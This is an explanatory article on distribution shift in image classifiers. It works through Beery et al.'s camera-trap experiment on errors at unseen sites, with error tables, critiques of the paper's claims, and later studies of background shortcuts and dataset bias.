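# Distribution shift in image recognition under the same nominal conditions: the argument of Beery et al. and how to test for it

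## What a test score promises

Distribution shift is a difference between how a model's training data was produced and how the data it is later used on is produced. In image recognition, where a program assigns a label such as "coyote" or "tumour" to a picture, this difference can raise the error rate sharply even when the same description fits both sets of pictures. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained animal classifiers on pictures from some wildlife cameras and found that the error rate roughly doubled on pictures from other cameras in the same region. They argued that the field lacked benchmarks (shared tests for comparing models) for places absent from the training data.

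### Held-out images and expected error

A developer divides a collection of images that people have labelled into three parts. An algorithm uses the first part, the training set, to adjust the model's parameters until the outputs agree with the labels. A large network can fit almost any labelling of its training images, even a random one, so accuracy on those images is weak evidence about accuracy on others. The developer therefore keeps back a test set and scores the finished model on it. The developer uses the third part, the validation set, to make all the choices along the way, such as which architecture to use or how long to train.

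Making those choices by test score would tune the model to the test images, leaving no unused data to reveal the mistake. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives this warning but concedes that practice is less clear-cut, because the accuracies it reports for its own experiments are really validation accuracies. Still, the split between training and test sets is basic to the field. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls it the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

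What the trick delivers is easiest to state with a little notation. Let P be the process that yields images x with labels y, treated as a probability distribution over pairs (x, y). A loss ℓ compares the model's answer f(x) with the true label; for a plain error rate it equals 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. The developer wants to know the expected error,

R(f; P) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] for a random pair (x, y) from P,

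which is the average over the endless stream of images that P would produce. Nobody can compute that. The developer can compute the average over n test images:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out three conditions under which R̂ is a valid measure of R. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must also be sampled independently from a single distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption), and there must be enough of them.

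The number of test images needed for a given precision can be calculated fairly exactly. Each image is scored 0 if classified correctly and 1 if not. Such a variable has a variance of at most 0.25, so the standard deviation of the test error over n images is at most √(0.25/n), and halving it takes four times as many images. *Dive into Deep Learning* calculates that 2,500 images bring one standard deviation down to one percentage point, and 10,000 images bring two standard deviations down to the same level. A more cautious bound, which holds for finite samples and not only in the limit, requires about 15,000.

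This arithmetic applies only to P. Suppose the images that arrive after deployment come from a different distribution, Q. The test set is still a good sample from P, and going from ten thousand test images to a million narrows the interval around R(f; P) without moving it closer to R(f; Q). In the textbook's extreme case, the same pictures of cats and dogs keep coming, but every label has flipped. A model with 2% error on its test set would then have 98% error, and no number of unlabelled pictures would reveal the change. Without some assumption that ties Q to P, a test score sets no limit on the error under Q.

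Real collections usually pool several sources, where a source is the unit that data come from and that changes at deployment, such as a camera location, a hospital or a laboratory batch. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten data sets with realistic shifts, give each source d its own distribution P_d. Their wildlife data cover 323 cameras, their tissue slides 5 hospitals and their cell images 51 experimental batches. The training distribution is then a mixture, Σ q_d P_d, in which q_d is the share of source d. If the developer shuffles the pooled images and sets some aside at random, the test images come from the same mixture, and the score estimates

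Σ q_d R(f; P_d),

a weighted average of the errors at sources that the model already knows. A hospital that supplied no images has q_d = 0, so its error does not enter the sum, however large it may be. Researchers call a score of this sort in-distribution (ID) and a score on sources absent from training out-of-distribution (OOD). Most of the widely used data sets, as Koh and colleagues point out, came into being for the i.i.d. setting and so yield only the ID number.

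### Covariate, label and concept shift

If a test score is to carry over to Q, something about the data has to stay put. The usual way to say what stays is to factor the joint distribution, which one can do in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y).

In the first version, we pick an image and then its label. In the second, we pick a class and then an image of that class. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), the first suits problems where the input causes the label, and the second suits those where the label causes the input. Recognition often fits the second, because the coyote causes the picture. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. Their definitions here follow Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*.

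Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a model learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The images look quite different, but a cat should still be labeled "cat".

Label shift is a change in how often each class appears, P(y), while the appearance of each class, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, someone might train a classifier on a thousand pictures of each of a thousand objects, then use it where nearly every picture shows one of a few common objects. Such a shift can change a model's score. Suppose a model gets 95% of deer pictures right and 70% of coyote pictures. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it scores 82.5%. The same model scores 72.5% where coyotes outnumber deer nine to one, and 92.5% where deer outnumber coyotes nine to one.

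Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the correct label for the same picture changes. Names for soft drinks vary across the United States, so people may label the same photograph of a soft drink "soda" in one region and "pop" in another.

These categories are cleaner than most real cases. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) calls covariate and label shift the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with. It notes the criticism that neither alone is enough for common tasks, and it studies a type of shift that includes both. Moving to a new wildlife camera, for example, changes the mix of species, which alters P(y), and puts each species in front of different rocks and bushes, which alters P(x | y).

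One could still call the move to a new site covariate shift, because when a picture determines its own label, P(y | x) cannot change unless the meaning of the label does. Clear photographs of animals nearly always determine their labels, but classifying the move this way helps less than one might hope. The standard correction for covariate shift weights each training image by Q(x)/P(x), the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one. The background at a new site never occurred in training, so P(x) is zero for images taken there, the ratio is infinite, and there are no old images to weight up.

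### The same nominal conditions

Two data sets have the same nominal conditions when a single description of the classes, collection procedure and kind of equipment fits both. Many distributions fit the same description, and P and Q may be any two of them.

A written protocol fixes only a few of the things that shape an image. It may specify a digital camera, a list of species and a file format, but rarely the angle of the sun, the distance to the subject, the background, the exposure, or how the camera's software sharpened and compressed the file. Some of these leave traces too faint for people to notice. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict, from those numbers alone, how an image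 had been taken and processed. With encoders trained on images and their captions, the classifier could identify which of six levels of JPEG compression had been applied with over 80% accuracy, where guessing gives about 17%. They then hid the central 95% of each photograph, to remove the subject, and tested whether a classifier could identify which of nine manufacturers had made the camera. Its accuracy was above 20% with every caption-trained encoder and above 30% with some, where guessing gives 11%.

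Such traces can also affect the prediction of what is in the picture. Ramos and colleagues found that they help when they correlate with the right class and hurt when they correlate with a wrong one. The team created these correlations deliberately and describes them as corner cases that may occur in practice, so the experiments show that the mechanism exists but not how often it matters. A hospital that uses one scanner for its sickest patients would create such a correlation unintentionally.

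### Data sets that a classifier can tell apart

The worry predates modern neural networks. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which of twelve popular recognition data sets an image came from. Most of these data sets were meant to be varied. With 1,000 training images from each, the best version was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as they added data. This was partly because some data sets had more city streets and others more countryside, and some had more professional photographs and others more snapshots. But when they cropped out only the cars from five of the data sets, a classifier could still identify the source of 61% of them, against 20% by chance. One data set had more side views, and another had more racing cars.

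Data sets can be distinguishable without causing a model to fail, so their second experiment bears more directly on test scores. They trained detectors and classifiers for cars and for people on each of six data sets and tested them on all six. For classifying images as containing a car, average precision (a score out of 100 for how well the true cases rank above the rest) had a mean of 53.4 on a model's own data set and 27.5 on the others. Results varied widely with the training set. Training on Caltech-101 gave 96.9 on its own data set and 26.7 on the others, while training on PASCAL VOC gave 35.2 and 32.6. For people, models trained on PASCAL or ImageNet did better on the other data sets than on their own, because two of the other test sets were so easy. A drop in score between two data sets therefore depends on both what the model failed to learn and how hard each test is.

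Torralba and Efros listed four likely causes:

- selection bias, a preference for certain kinds of image;
- capture bias, the habits of photographers, who tend to put the object in the middle;
- label bias, where one annotator writes "grass" and another "lawn", which is concept shift under an older name;
- negative set bias, an unrepresentative sample of everything that is *not* the object.

They tested the last by adding other collections' negatives to the test. Car detection on one data set, SUN09, fell from 67.6 to 53.8.

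Networks can still tell data sets apart when the collections are larger. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to identify which of three huge sets of web images a picture came from, and it reached 84.7% accuracy, against 33.3% by chance. As a control, they repeated the test with "data sets" that were random portions of a single collection. The network could then only memorise which image belonged where, and it learned nothing that carried over to new images, as expected for samples from one distribution.

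Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring*, trace much of the network's accuracy in telling the data sets apart to the images' original resolution, which leaves faint marks when all the images are resized to the same size. They gave three trained classifiers meaningless computer-generated textures, 100 pixels square, and each classifier assigned about three quarters or more of them to the data set in which that size is common. When they grouped the real images by content, without using the data set labels, the groups matched the data sets only 46.95% of the time.

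That result corrects a common reading of the game, though perhaps less than the two researchers claim. A linear classifier on the same content features still reached 66.91%, so either the features retain some technical traces or the collections differ in content in ways that grouping misses. The distinction matters less than it seems when judging a test score, because a resizing trace and a larger share of racing cars are both differences in P(x), and either can do harm if the model depends on it.

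### Camera traps

The 2011 data sets had different makers and purposes, so they hardly count as collected under the same nominal conditions. A sharper test needs many sources that differ in location and as little else as possible. Wildlife biologists had already been collecting such data for other purposes.

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when heat or motion triggers it. A single study may use hundreds. In the collection that Beery and colleagues assembled, each trigger produces a burst of one to five frames at about one per second, and someone visits about once a month to change the batteries and the memory card. Wind, or warm air rising from the ground, also triggers the cameras, so many frames are empty. Experts sort the pictures by hand, and this labour is the main reason for wanting a classifier. Ecologists would like to train it on a few pilot locations and use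 it at all the others.

These pictures suit the question for three reasons. The camera does not move, so the background stays nearly constant within a site and changes completely between sites. The trigger is automatic, so no photographer is choosing good light or centring the subject. The full Caltech collection has 243,187 images from 140 sites, so a researcher can keep whole sites out of training and still have plenty for both training and testing.

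The control is incomplete. Beery and colleagues note that locations differ in species frequency, vegetation, man-made clutter, weather, camera type and camera orientation, among other things. The constant background, though convenient, also creates a problem. Each site has its own mix of species, and if one camera photographs mostly bobcats, the rocks in its frame predict "bobcat" fairly well. Such a feature is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Held-out pictures from the same camera contain the same rocks, so testing on a random split cannot distinguish a model that has learned the rocks from one that has learned the animal.

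## The camera-trap experiment of Beery, Van Horn and Perona

Splitting the data by camera avoids this problem. Beery and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures from ten cameras, then measured the error on other pictures from those cameras and on pictures from cameras that had supplied no training images. They called the training cameras cis-locations and the unseen ones trans-locations, from the Latin for "on this side" and "across".

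### The images and the split

The team picked 20 of the 140 sites in the Caltech collection at random, all in the American Southwest. Because the sites share a region, their plants and animals are broadly the same, so the task was to recognise familiar species against an unfamiliar background. The data set, CCT-20, has 57,868 images, each with one of 15 class labels or the label "empty". Some classes are single species (coyote, bobcat, raccoon), some are groups (bird, rodent), and one is "car".

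Biologists had already labelled the bursts of frames. To get boxes around the animals, the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and told them which animal to look for. Between three and ten workers drew boxes on each image. The team kept the many bad pictures, in which animals are in the dark, blurred, tiny, hidden behind a bush, camouflaged, or so close to the lens that only a flank is visible. When one frame is too hard, biologists flip back and forth through the burst to see what moved, so the team scored the models both on single frames and on whole bursts.

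Beery et al. used images from nine randomly chosen locations as the trans test set and images from one more as the trans validation set. They assigned images from the other ten locations to sets by date.

| Set | Locations | Days | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | even | 13,553 |
| Cis validation | the same 10 | even | 3,484 |
| Cis test | the same 10 | odd | 15,827 |
| Trans validation | 1 other | all | 1,725 |
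| Trans test | 9 others | all | 23,275 |

These counts add up to 57,864, four fewer than the stated total. The paper also describes the cis validation set as 5% of the even-day images, but by these counts it is about 20%. Neither discrepancy changes the results, but anyone rebuilding the split should start from the published files in LILA BC (the Labeled Information Library of Alexandria), an online repository of wildlife data.

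Beery and colleagues alternated days between the training set and the cis test set so that both would cover the same seasons. They wanted to measure the effect of a new place without the effect of a new season. They found that the more obvious split, training on the earlier months and testing on the later ones, made the cis test harder, because the vegetation and the mix of species change with the seasons.

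### Classification errors

The classifier was Inception-v3, a neural network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. It takes a square image 299 pixels wide, so a distant rabbit in a full camera-trap frame becomes very small. During training the team randomly cropped, mirrored and recoloured the images, a standard way to make a network less sensitive to such changes.

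They also tracked the error on both validation sets during training and saved two versions of each model, one they expected to do best at the old locations and one they expected to do best at the new ones. The trans results therefore benefit from some labelled pictures of an unfamiliar site. A developer without such pictures would have to keep the version that looked best at the old sites, and would probably see a somewhat larger gap.

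With all 16 labels, the model misclassified 20.83% of the cis test images and 41.08% of the trans test images. To test whether having to separate empty frames from animals was causing the network to memorise backgrounds, Beery et al. removed the empty frames and retrained it. The error rates hardly changed, at 19.06% and 41.04%.

Next they trained a classifier on crops that contained only the part of each image inside the box around the animal. Its error rates were 8.14% and 19.56%.

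They used two scoring rules for whole bursts. Under the "most confident" rule, the model's most confident prediction for any frame stands for the whole burst. Under the "oracle" rule, the burst counts as correct if the model gets any of its frames right. Ecologists could not use the oracle rule in practice, because it requires knowing the answer, but it gives an optimistic limit on how much bursts could help.

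| Input and scoring | Cis error (%) | Trans error (%) | Gap (points) | Increase relative to cis error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images, single frames | 19.06 | 41.04 | 21.98 | 115% |
| Whole images, most confident | 17.70 | 34.53 | 16.83 | 95% |
| Whole images, oracle | 14.92 | 28.69 | 13.77 | 92% |
| Crops, single frames | 8.14 | 19.56 | 11.42 | 140% |
| Crops, most confident | 7.06 | 15.77 | 8.71 | 123% |
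| Crops, oracle | 5.52 | 12.06 | 6.54 | 118% |

The paper's discussion of its best case, crops with oracle scoring, mistakenly gives the increase in error as 92%, which is the figure for whole images. The correct figure is 118%, as in the paper's own table: (12.06 − 5.52) / 5.52 = 1.18. Beery's doctoral thesis, *Where the Wild Things Are* (2023), reprints the paper with the wrong figure.

### Points and percentages

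Did cropping help the classifier cope with new places? Write e_C for the cis error and e_T for the trans error. The gap in points is

Δ = e_T − e_C,

and the relative increase is

ρ = (e_T − e_C) / e_C = e_T / e_C − 1.

Cropping cut Δ from about 22 points to about 11 but raised ρ from 115% to 140%. ρ could rise while Δ fell because ρ depends only on the ratio of the two errors. Cropping removed 57% of the errors at familiar sites and 52% of those at new sites, so the ratio rose from 2.15 to 2.40. If a change to the model halved both errors exactly, Δ would halve and ρ would not change.

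For someone with 10,000 animal pictures from new cameras, the increase in error in percentage points matters more than the relative increase. At these rates the whole-image classifier would mislabel about 4,100 of them, some 2,200 more than its cis score would predict. The crop classifier would mislabel about 1,960, or 1,140 more than predicted, so it is clearly the one to use. The relative increase is useful for judging how far to trust a cis score. The crop classifier's error at new sites was 2.4 times its cis error, so its cis score was the more misleading of the two.

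A relative gap also needs a stated base, because the same gap can be divided by the error or by the accuracy. Whole-image accuracy fell from 80.94% to 58.96%, a relative loss of 27%, and crop accuracy fell from 91.86% to 80.44%, a relative loss of 12%. Cropping therefore more than halved the gap relative to accuracy, but widened it relative to error.

The relative increase in error is sensitive to labeling mistakes because it is calculated by dividing by the small error at old sites. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, note that some CCT-20 frames are labeled with an animal that is not visible, because every frame in a burst got the same label. In a larger collection from the same region, Beery estimates that up to 5% of the labels are wrong. Suppose 5% of the whole-image labels in CCT-20 were also wrong, at both old and new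 sites, and each counted as a mistake by the model. Subtracting these mistakes would leave errors of 14.06% at old sites and 36.04% at new ones. The gap would still be 21.98 points, but the relative increase would go from 115% to 156%.

The choice between absolute and relative increases in error matters most when comparing studies. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites an experiment in which Schneider and colleagues trained six networks on 47,279 images from Canadian parks. The best network was right 95.6% of the time at the training locations and 68.7% at others. This 27-point gap is not far from the 22 points Beery et al. found for whole images in 2018. The relative increase in error, however, was 611%, compared with 115% in 2018, mainly because the Canadian network made so few mistakes at the training locations.

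### Finding the animal

Beery and colleagues also tested detectors, which draw boxes around animals. They used two versions of Faster R-CNN, a common detector design, each built on a different network. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two covered.

A detector assigns a confidence score to every box, and the user ignores boxes that score below a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of real animals that the detector finds, but usually reduces precision, the share of its boxes that are right. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Mean average precision (mAP), given here out of 100, is the mean of the average precisions for each class.

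| Scoring | Detector | Cis mAP | Trans mAP | Gap (points) | Increase in (100 − mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frames | ResNet | 77.10 | 70.17 | 6.93 | 30% |
| Single frames | Inception | 77.57 | 71.37 | 6.20 | 28% |
| Most confident | ResNet | 84.78 | 84.09 | 0.69 | 5% |
| Most confident | Inception | 86.22 | 85.44 | 0.78 | 6% |
| Oracle | ResNet | 94.95 | 92.13 | 2.82 | 56% |
| Oracle | Inception | 95.04 | 93.09 | 1.95 | 39% |

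On single frames, the detectors scored about 77 at the old sites and 71 at the new ones. The difference nearly disappeared when each burst was scored by its most confident frame. Detecting animals therefore generalized to new sites much better than classifying them did, which is why many later camera-trap systems run a general detector before a classifier.

The relative measure can be misleading, as the oracle rows show. With the ResNet detector, the gap under oracle scoring is 2.82 points, well under half the gap on single frames, but the relative increase is nearly twice as large. This is because oracle scoring left the detector only 5.05 points short of a perfect score at the old sites, so losing another 2.82 points increases the shortfall by 56%. The same loss would increase the single-frame shortfall of 22.90 points by only 12%.

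Even so, at the setting that found 95% of the animals, the detectors' precision was 1%, so a biologist would have to look through about 9,500 boxes to see 95 animals.

### Other explanations that the team checked

Label shift, a change in the mix of classes, could raise the error on its own. Beery and colleagues plotted the number of test images per class at the old sites against the number at the new ones and found the two distributions similar. They concluded that the class mix "probably does not account for the performance loss".

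One can check how strong that argument is. Let p_k and q_k be the shares of class k in the cis and trans test sets, and let e_k be the error on that class. If only the mix changed, the overall error would rise by

Σ (q_k − p_k) e_k ≤ D × (e_max − e_min),

where D is the share of images that would have to change class to turn one mix into the other, and e_max and e_min are the errors on the hardest and easiest classes. Say those two differ by 40 points. To produce the whole-image gap of 22 points, D would have to be at least 0.55, and a difference that large would stand out in any plot. For the crop gap of 11.4 points, 0.29 would be enough. That is harder to exclude by eye, especially as the team's plot has logarithmic axes, on which a class can be twice as common in one set as in the other and still lie close to the diagonal. Label shift therefore cannot explain most of the whole-image gap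 under this assumption, but it may contribute to the smaller one.

The mix still differs from one camera site to the next, even though the totals over nine or ten sites are similar.

A supplement to the paper examines the effects of the number of images per location, the number of training locations and the choice of validation location. The choice of validation location is worth checking because images from a single camera, with its own unusual mix of animals, determine which version of the model is used in the trans test.

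Beery and colleagues also tried to express the gap as an amount of data. They plotted each class's error against its number of training examples and fitted a line through the classes. According to the fitted lines, a class needed 500 examples to reach an error of 5.33% on crops (or 18% on whole images) at old sites, and 10,000 to reach the same error at new sites. The paper's claim of a 20-fold increase in data comes from this comparison.

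The evidence for this number is weak. The lines have a mean r² of 0.261, so the number of examples accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in error between classes. The comparison is also between different animals rather than different sample sizes of the same animal, and a badger may be harder to recognise than an opossum for reasons unrelated to its rarity. Finally, 10,000 examples of one class would be about three quarters of the training set, so the trans line has probably been extended well past the most common class.

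### The argument about benchmarks

From these results the paper moves to a claim about the field as a whole. The reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. People use recognition systems in places that supplied no training images. The paper's examples include cars in new cities and security cameras in new buildings.
2. The popular benchmarks, such as ImageNet and COCO (photographs of everyday objects with boxes around them), take their training and test images from the same distribution.
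3. A low error on the training distribution does not guarantee a low error elsewhere.
4. Therefore the popular benchmarks cannot show how well models generalise to new places, and researchers need data sets with some places held out.

People clearly use these systems in new places, and with camera traps this is the normal case. One good counterexample is enough to show that low error at the training locations does not guarantee low error at new ones. The experiment provides one, so the nine test cameras did not need to be typical.

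The finding that classifiers make more errors at new sites is well supported, but the size of the increase depends on the model, the training data and the sites. That size would matter a great deal for a prediction that errors double at new sites. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) collects results that differ widely. A classifier trained in the United States was 81.8% accurate on Canadian images of the same species, and one in Gabon was 90% accurate at 227 camera stations that its developers had held out.

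Benchmark scores that are too high can still help researchers pick the better method if they put models in the right order. The 2018 experiment can't show whether they do, because it covered only one classifier architecture. Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, later trained nine newer architectures on CCT-20 and scored them on its validation images. ResNeXt-50 was the best of the nine at familiar locations, with 86.8% accuracy, and the worst at the new one, with 35.8%. EfficientViT-L3 was second from last at familiar locations, with 83.5%, and the best at the new one, with 60.4%. These results show that the order can change, but they don't reliably rank the architectures, because the trans validation images all come from a single camera.

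The step about popular benchmarks is the least secure. ImageNet's test images come from the same process as its training images, but that process gathered photographs by many people in many places, so most test photographs probably show a spot that appears nowhere in the training set. Beery and colleagues themselves say that this variety lets algorithms average over background clutter and photographers' styles. In that sense ImageNet does test models on new places, if only the sort where people take and share pictures, but it does not test them on a different way of taking pictures, such as a camera triggered in the dark by a motion sensor. The failure of a classifier at nine new cameras after training on ten fixed ones is therefore poor evidence of how much an ImageNet score overstates a model's accuracy. Measuring that requires collecting new test images for ImageNet itself.

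The experiment does not establish the paper's bolder claim that current systems are "glorified pattern-matching machines" and not intelligent visual learners. A system that had properly learned what a bobcat looks like might still do worse at a site where the bobcats are further away and the flash is weaker. Knowing how well people do on the same frames would help rule this out, but the paper acknowledges, in its discussion of detection, that human performance on single frames is unclear.

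Even so, the practical recommendation influenced iWildCam, a yearly competition that Beery and others ran from 2018 with test cameras that do not appear in training. According to Beery, entrants in the first edition only had to determine whether a picture contained an animal. That edition used 70 locations for training and 68 for testing, and ten teams took part. In 2019 the training cameras were in the Southwest and the test cameras in Idaho, and the organisers' baseline classifier was right only 27.6% of the time. The 2020 edition had 552 cameras in 12 countries and later became part of the WILDS benchmark.

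More benchmarks are now available, but testing habits have changed less. Fang and colleagues used CCT-20 but tested their models only at the training locations, because they were studying a different question. Fergus and colleagues report an mAP of 0.984 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for a detector of British wildlife, measured on images from the same pool of sites and cameras as the training images. They state this clearly and leave tests at new sites to future work.

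### How much of the gap comes from the change of site

A model can score worse on a second test set because it was not trained at those locations or because the images there are harder to classify. The 2018 design does not separate these causes, since no model was trained on the nine trans test cameras. One solution would be to train a second model on images from alternate days at those nine cameras. Every site would then have one score from a model trained there and one from a model trained elsewhere.

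Models that trained on neither group of sites offer a rougher check. *WildIng* (2026) reports results for several of them on crops from the two test sets. CLIP, a general model that learned from captioned images, was 39.1% accurate on the cis test and 34.7% on the trans test without any training on camera traps. BioCLIP, a relative of CLIP for biology, got 21.1% and 14.5%. Both sets were equally new to these models, so familiarity cannot explain the lower trans scores, and the trans images seem to be somewhat harder.

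How much of the 2018 gap this explains again depends on the measure. In the same paper, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features at the cis-locations was 78.1% accurate there and 67.2% accurate at the trans-locations. CLIP's untrained gap of 4.5 points is about two fifths of this 10.9-point gap. In relative terms, the trained classifier's error rose by 50% and the untrained model's by only 7%, which suggests that difficulty plays a small part. Neither calculation can be exactly right, because a model that fails on most pictures at any location responds to hard images differently from one that mostly succeeds. WildCLIP, the best performer in that comparison, was also trained on the cis-locations and was 91.7% accurate there and 84.5% accurate at the trans-locations, so a gap remains with much stronger models than those of 2018.

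The alternating days raise a different problem. A test image from an odd day has training images from the day before and the day after, taken by the same camera in the same season, and perhaps showing the same coyote on the same path. This is a good way to hold the season constant, but nobody uses a classifier like this. A real user trains it on past images and applies it to future ones. Let e_later be the error at the training cameras some months after the training period. Then

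e_T − e_C = (e_T − e_later) + (e_later − e_C).

The first term on the right is the error added by moving to a new place, and the second is the error added by time passing at an old one. The experiment measures only their sum. If e_later is well above e_C, as the team's trouble with a single cut-off date suggests, then the cis score makes the model look more accurate than it would be at the same places later, and the gap overstates the error added by moving.

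The cameras also differed. The paper's examples from three locations show three types of camera, two with infrared light and one with a white flash. The nominal conditions are still the same, since "motion-triggered camera in the American Southwest" describes every camera, but a change of location can also be a change of equipment. The trans test has 23,275 images, but they come from nine cameras, some of which took many more images than others, so another random draw of nine might have given a noticeably different error.

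The cis score is a poor guide to performance at new sites, whether the extra errors came from unfamiliar places, harder places or different cameras. A developer who relied on it would have expected an error rate of 8% and got 20%. The cause still matters for deciding what to do about the errors.

### Whether memorised backgrounds are the cause

Later papers often cite the 2018 experiment, with varying confidence, for the claim that the models had memorised the backgrounds. Fergus and colleagues write that a model learns to associate species with the backgrounds, vegetation and lighting of particular stations rather than with the animals. Fergus attributes the inflated scores "largely" to backgrounds that models learn to exploit. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) is more cautious, describing poor generalisation as "thought to be caused by"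 such overfitting. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) says that the classifiers "may rely on" the backgrounds, which is about as much as the experiment supports.

The experiment varied the location, and with it the background, lighting, camera, angle and local mix of species, so it did not test the effect of the background alone. The comparison of whole images with crops comes closest to such a test, but its result is ambiguous. If memorised backgrounds caused most of the extra errors at new sites, removing most of the background should have reduced errors by a larger proportion there than at old sites, but it reduced them by a slightly smaller one. However, cropping also enlarges the animal in the network's input, because the whole scene no longer has to fit into 299 pixels. This helps at all sites and could hide a separate benefit of removing the background at new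 ones.

The team also tried a training method that penalises a network for retaining information about where an image was taken. It did no better than ordinary training. This could mean that location-specific features were not the main problem, or that the method failed to remove them.

Vyskočil and Picek came closer to a direct test by comparing whole images, crops, and crops from which a segmentation program had removed the remaining background. The accuracy gap between the cis and trans validation sets, in percentage points, was as follows:

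| Classifier | Whole images | Crops | Crops without background |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 30.0 | 14.4 | 16.5 |
| BEiTV2 | 32.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 |
| EfficientViT-L3 | 23.1 | 10.3 | 11.3 |

Cropping at least halved the gap for all three classifiers. Unlike in 2018, it also removed a larger share of the errors at the new location than at the old ones, which fits the idea that backgrounds had done harm. But removing the rest of the background made little further difference, and it slightly widened the gap for two of the three classifiers. The test is not decisive, because the segmentation program made mistakes on infrared images and small animals, and the new location is again that one camera.

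Backgrounds can mislead a camera-trap model. In *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020), networks falsely detected animals in empty scenes until the researchers painted out a watering fountain. The CCT-20 results don't show how much of the gap such cases account for. With almost all of the background removed, the three newer classifiers still lost between 11 and 17 points at the new camera, and some of that loss probably comes from differences in the animals' size, pose and lighting there.

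## What can differ between sites that look alike on paper

A new site usually differs in several ways at once, and an overall score does not separate their effects. Fergus cites an evaluation of camera-trap platforms on users' own images that found generally low to moderate recall for species and concluded that most users would still need to review the predictions. Users who get such a result need to know the cause, because the remedy depends on it. For example, training on more varied backgrounds will not help at a site whose experts label doubtful cases by a different rule.

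The table lists five common causes and a check for each. Most of the checks need some labelled images from the new site.

| Cause | Check | Sign that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Remove the object, or paste it onto another background | The score stays well above chance without the object, or drops when the background changes |
| Viewpoint, distance and vegetation | Score whole images and crops separately, by habitat and by the object's size | Errors concentrate on small or half-hidden objects, and cropping helps |
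| Camera and lighting | Score each device separately, and colour images separately from infrared ones | Scores differ between devices at the same site |
| Class frequencies | Compare recall and false-alarm rate, class by class | Precision changes while these two rates stay the same |
| Labelling practice | Have one person relabel a sample from both sites | The score changes although the images do not |

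### Backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, devised a test that anyone with outlines of the objects can repeat. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one test set the new background came from another image of the same class, and in a second from an image of a random class. Both sets contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background. This difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet.

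The set with matching backgrounds is an important control. A ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on matching backgrounds and 76.3% on random ones. About 14 of the 20 points lost between the original photographs and the random backgrounds were already lost when the background fitted the class, so comparing only those two sets would overstate the effect of a mismatched background.

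Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on backgrounds alone. These networks classified about 40 to 50% of normal photographs correctly, compared with 11% by chance, so backgrounds contain information about the class. But an ordinary network may not use much of it. Networks trained on all of ImageNet scored only 12 to 21% when shown backgrounds alone.

A fixed camera gives a network more opportunity to learn backgrounds. Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues (2025), in *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset*, studied this without any artificial editing. They paired 5,070 camera-trap videos of chimpanzees with videos from the same cameras in which no chimpanzee appears, mostly recorded within an hour of each other. The task was to recognise what the chimpanzee is doing. They trained some networks on the chimpanzee videos and others on the empty ones, to which they gave the behaviour labels of the paired video.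 They then tested all of them on chimpanzee videos. These are the mean average precisions for one design, a ResNet-50 adapted to video:

| Training data | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee videos | 49.3 | 30.9 |
| Empty videos | 31.7 | 21.4 |
| Class frequencies only, no images | 14.7 | 14.9 |

Brookes and colleagues emphasise the ratio of the second row to the first, which was at least 0.65 for every network. Both rows include points that anyone could get by knowing how common each behaviour is, so the ratio overstates the background's contribution. Once those points are subtracted, the empty videos account for about half of what the network learned at familiar cameras (17.0 of 34.6 points) and two fifths at new ones (6.5 of 16.0).

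Some of what a network learns from backgrounds therefore holds at sites outside the training set. This makes sense, since chimpanzees climb where there are trees and feed at termite mounds. A background is a shortcut only to the extent that its link with the label is specific to the training sites. When the team combined the features of the two networks, the score at new cameras rose from 30.9 to 39.2.

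Removing all background can also lower accuracy. When Vyskočil and Picek erased it from their crops, overall accuracy fell for all three classifiers on all three data sets, though segmentation errors may explain part of the drop.

### Viewpoint, distance and vegetation

An animal twice as far from the camera covers a quarter as many pixels, and a leaf over its head may hide the one feature that distinguishes it from a related species. A camera on a steep bank may photograph animals' backs, while one elsewhere photographs their flanks. A survey protocol may specify the camera's height but let distance, obstruction and viewing angle vary with the terrain.

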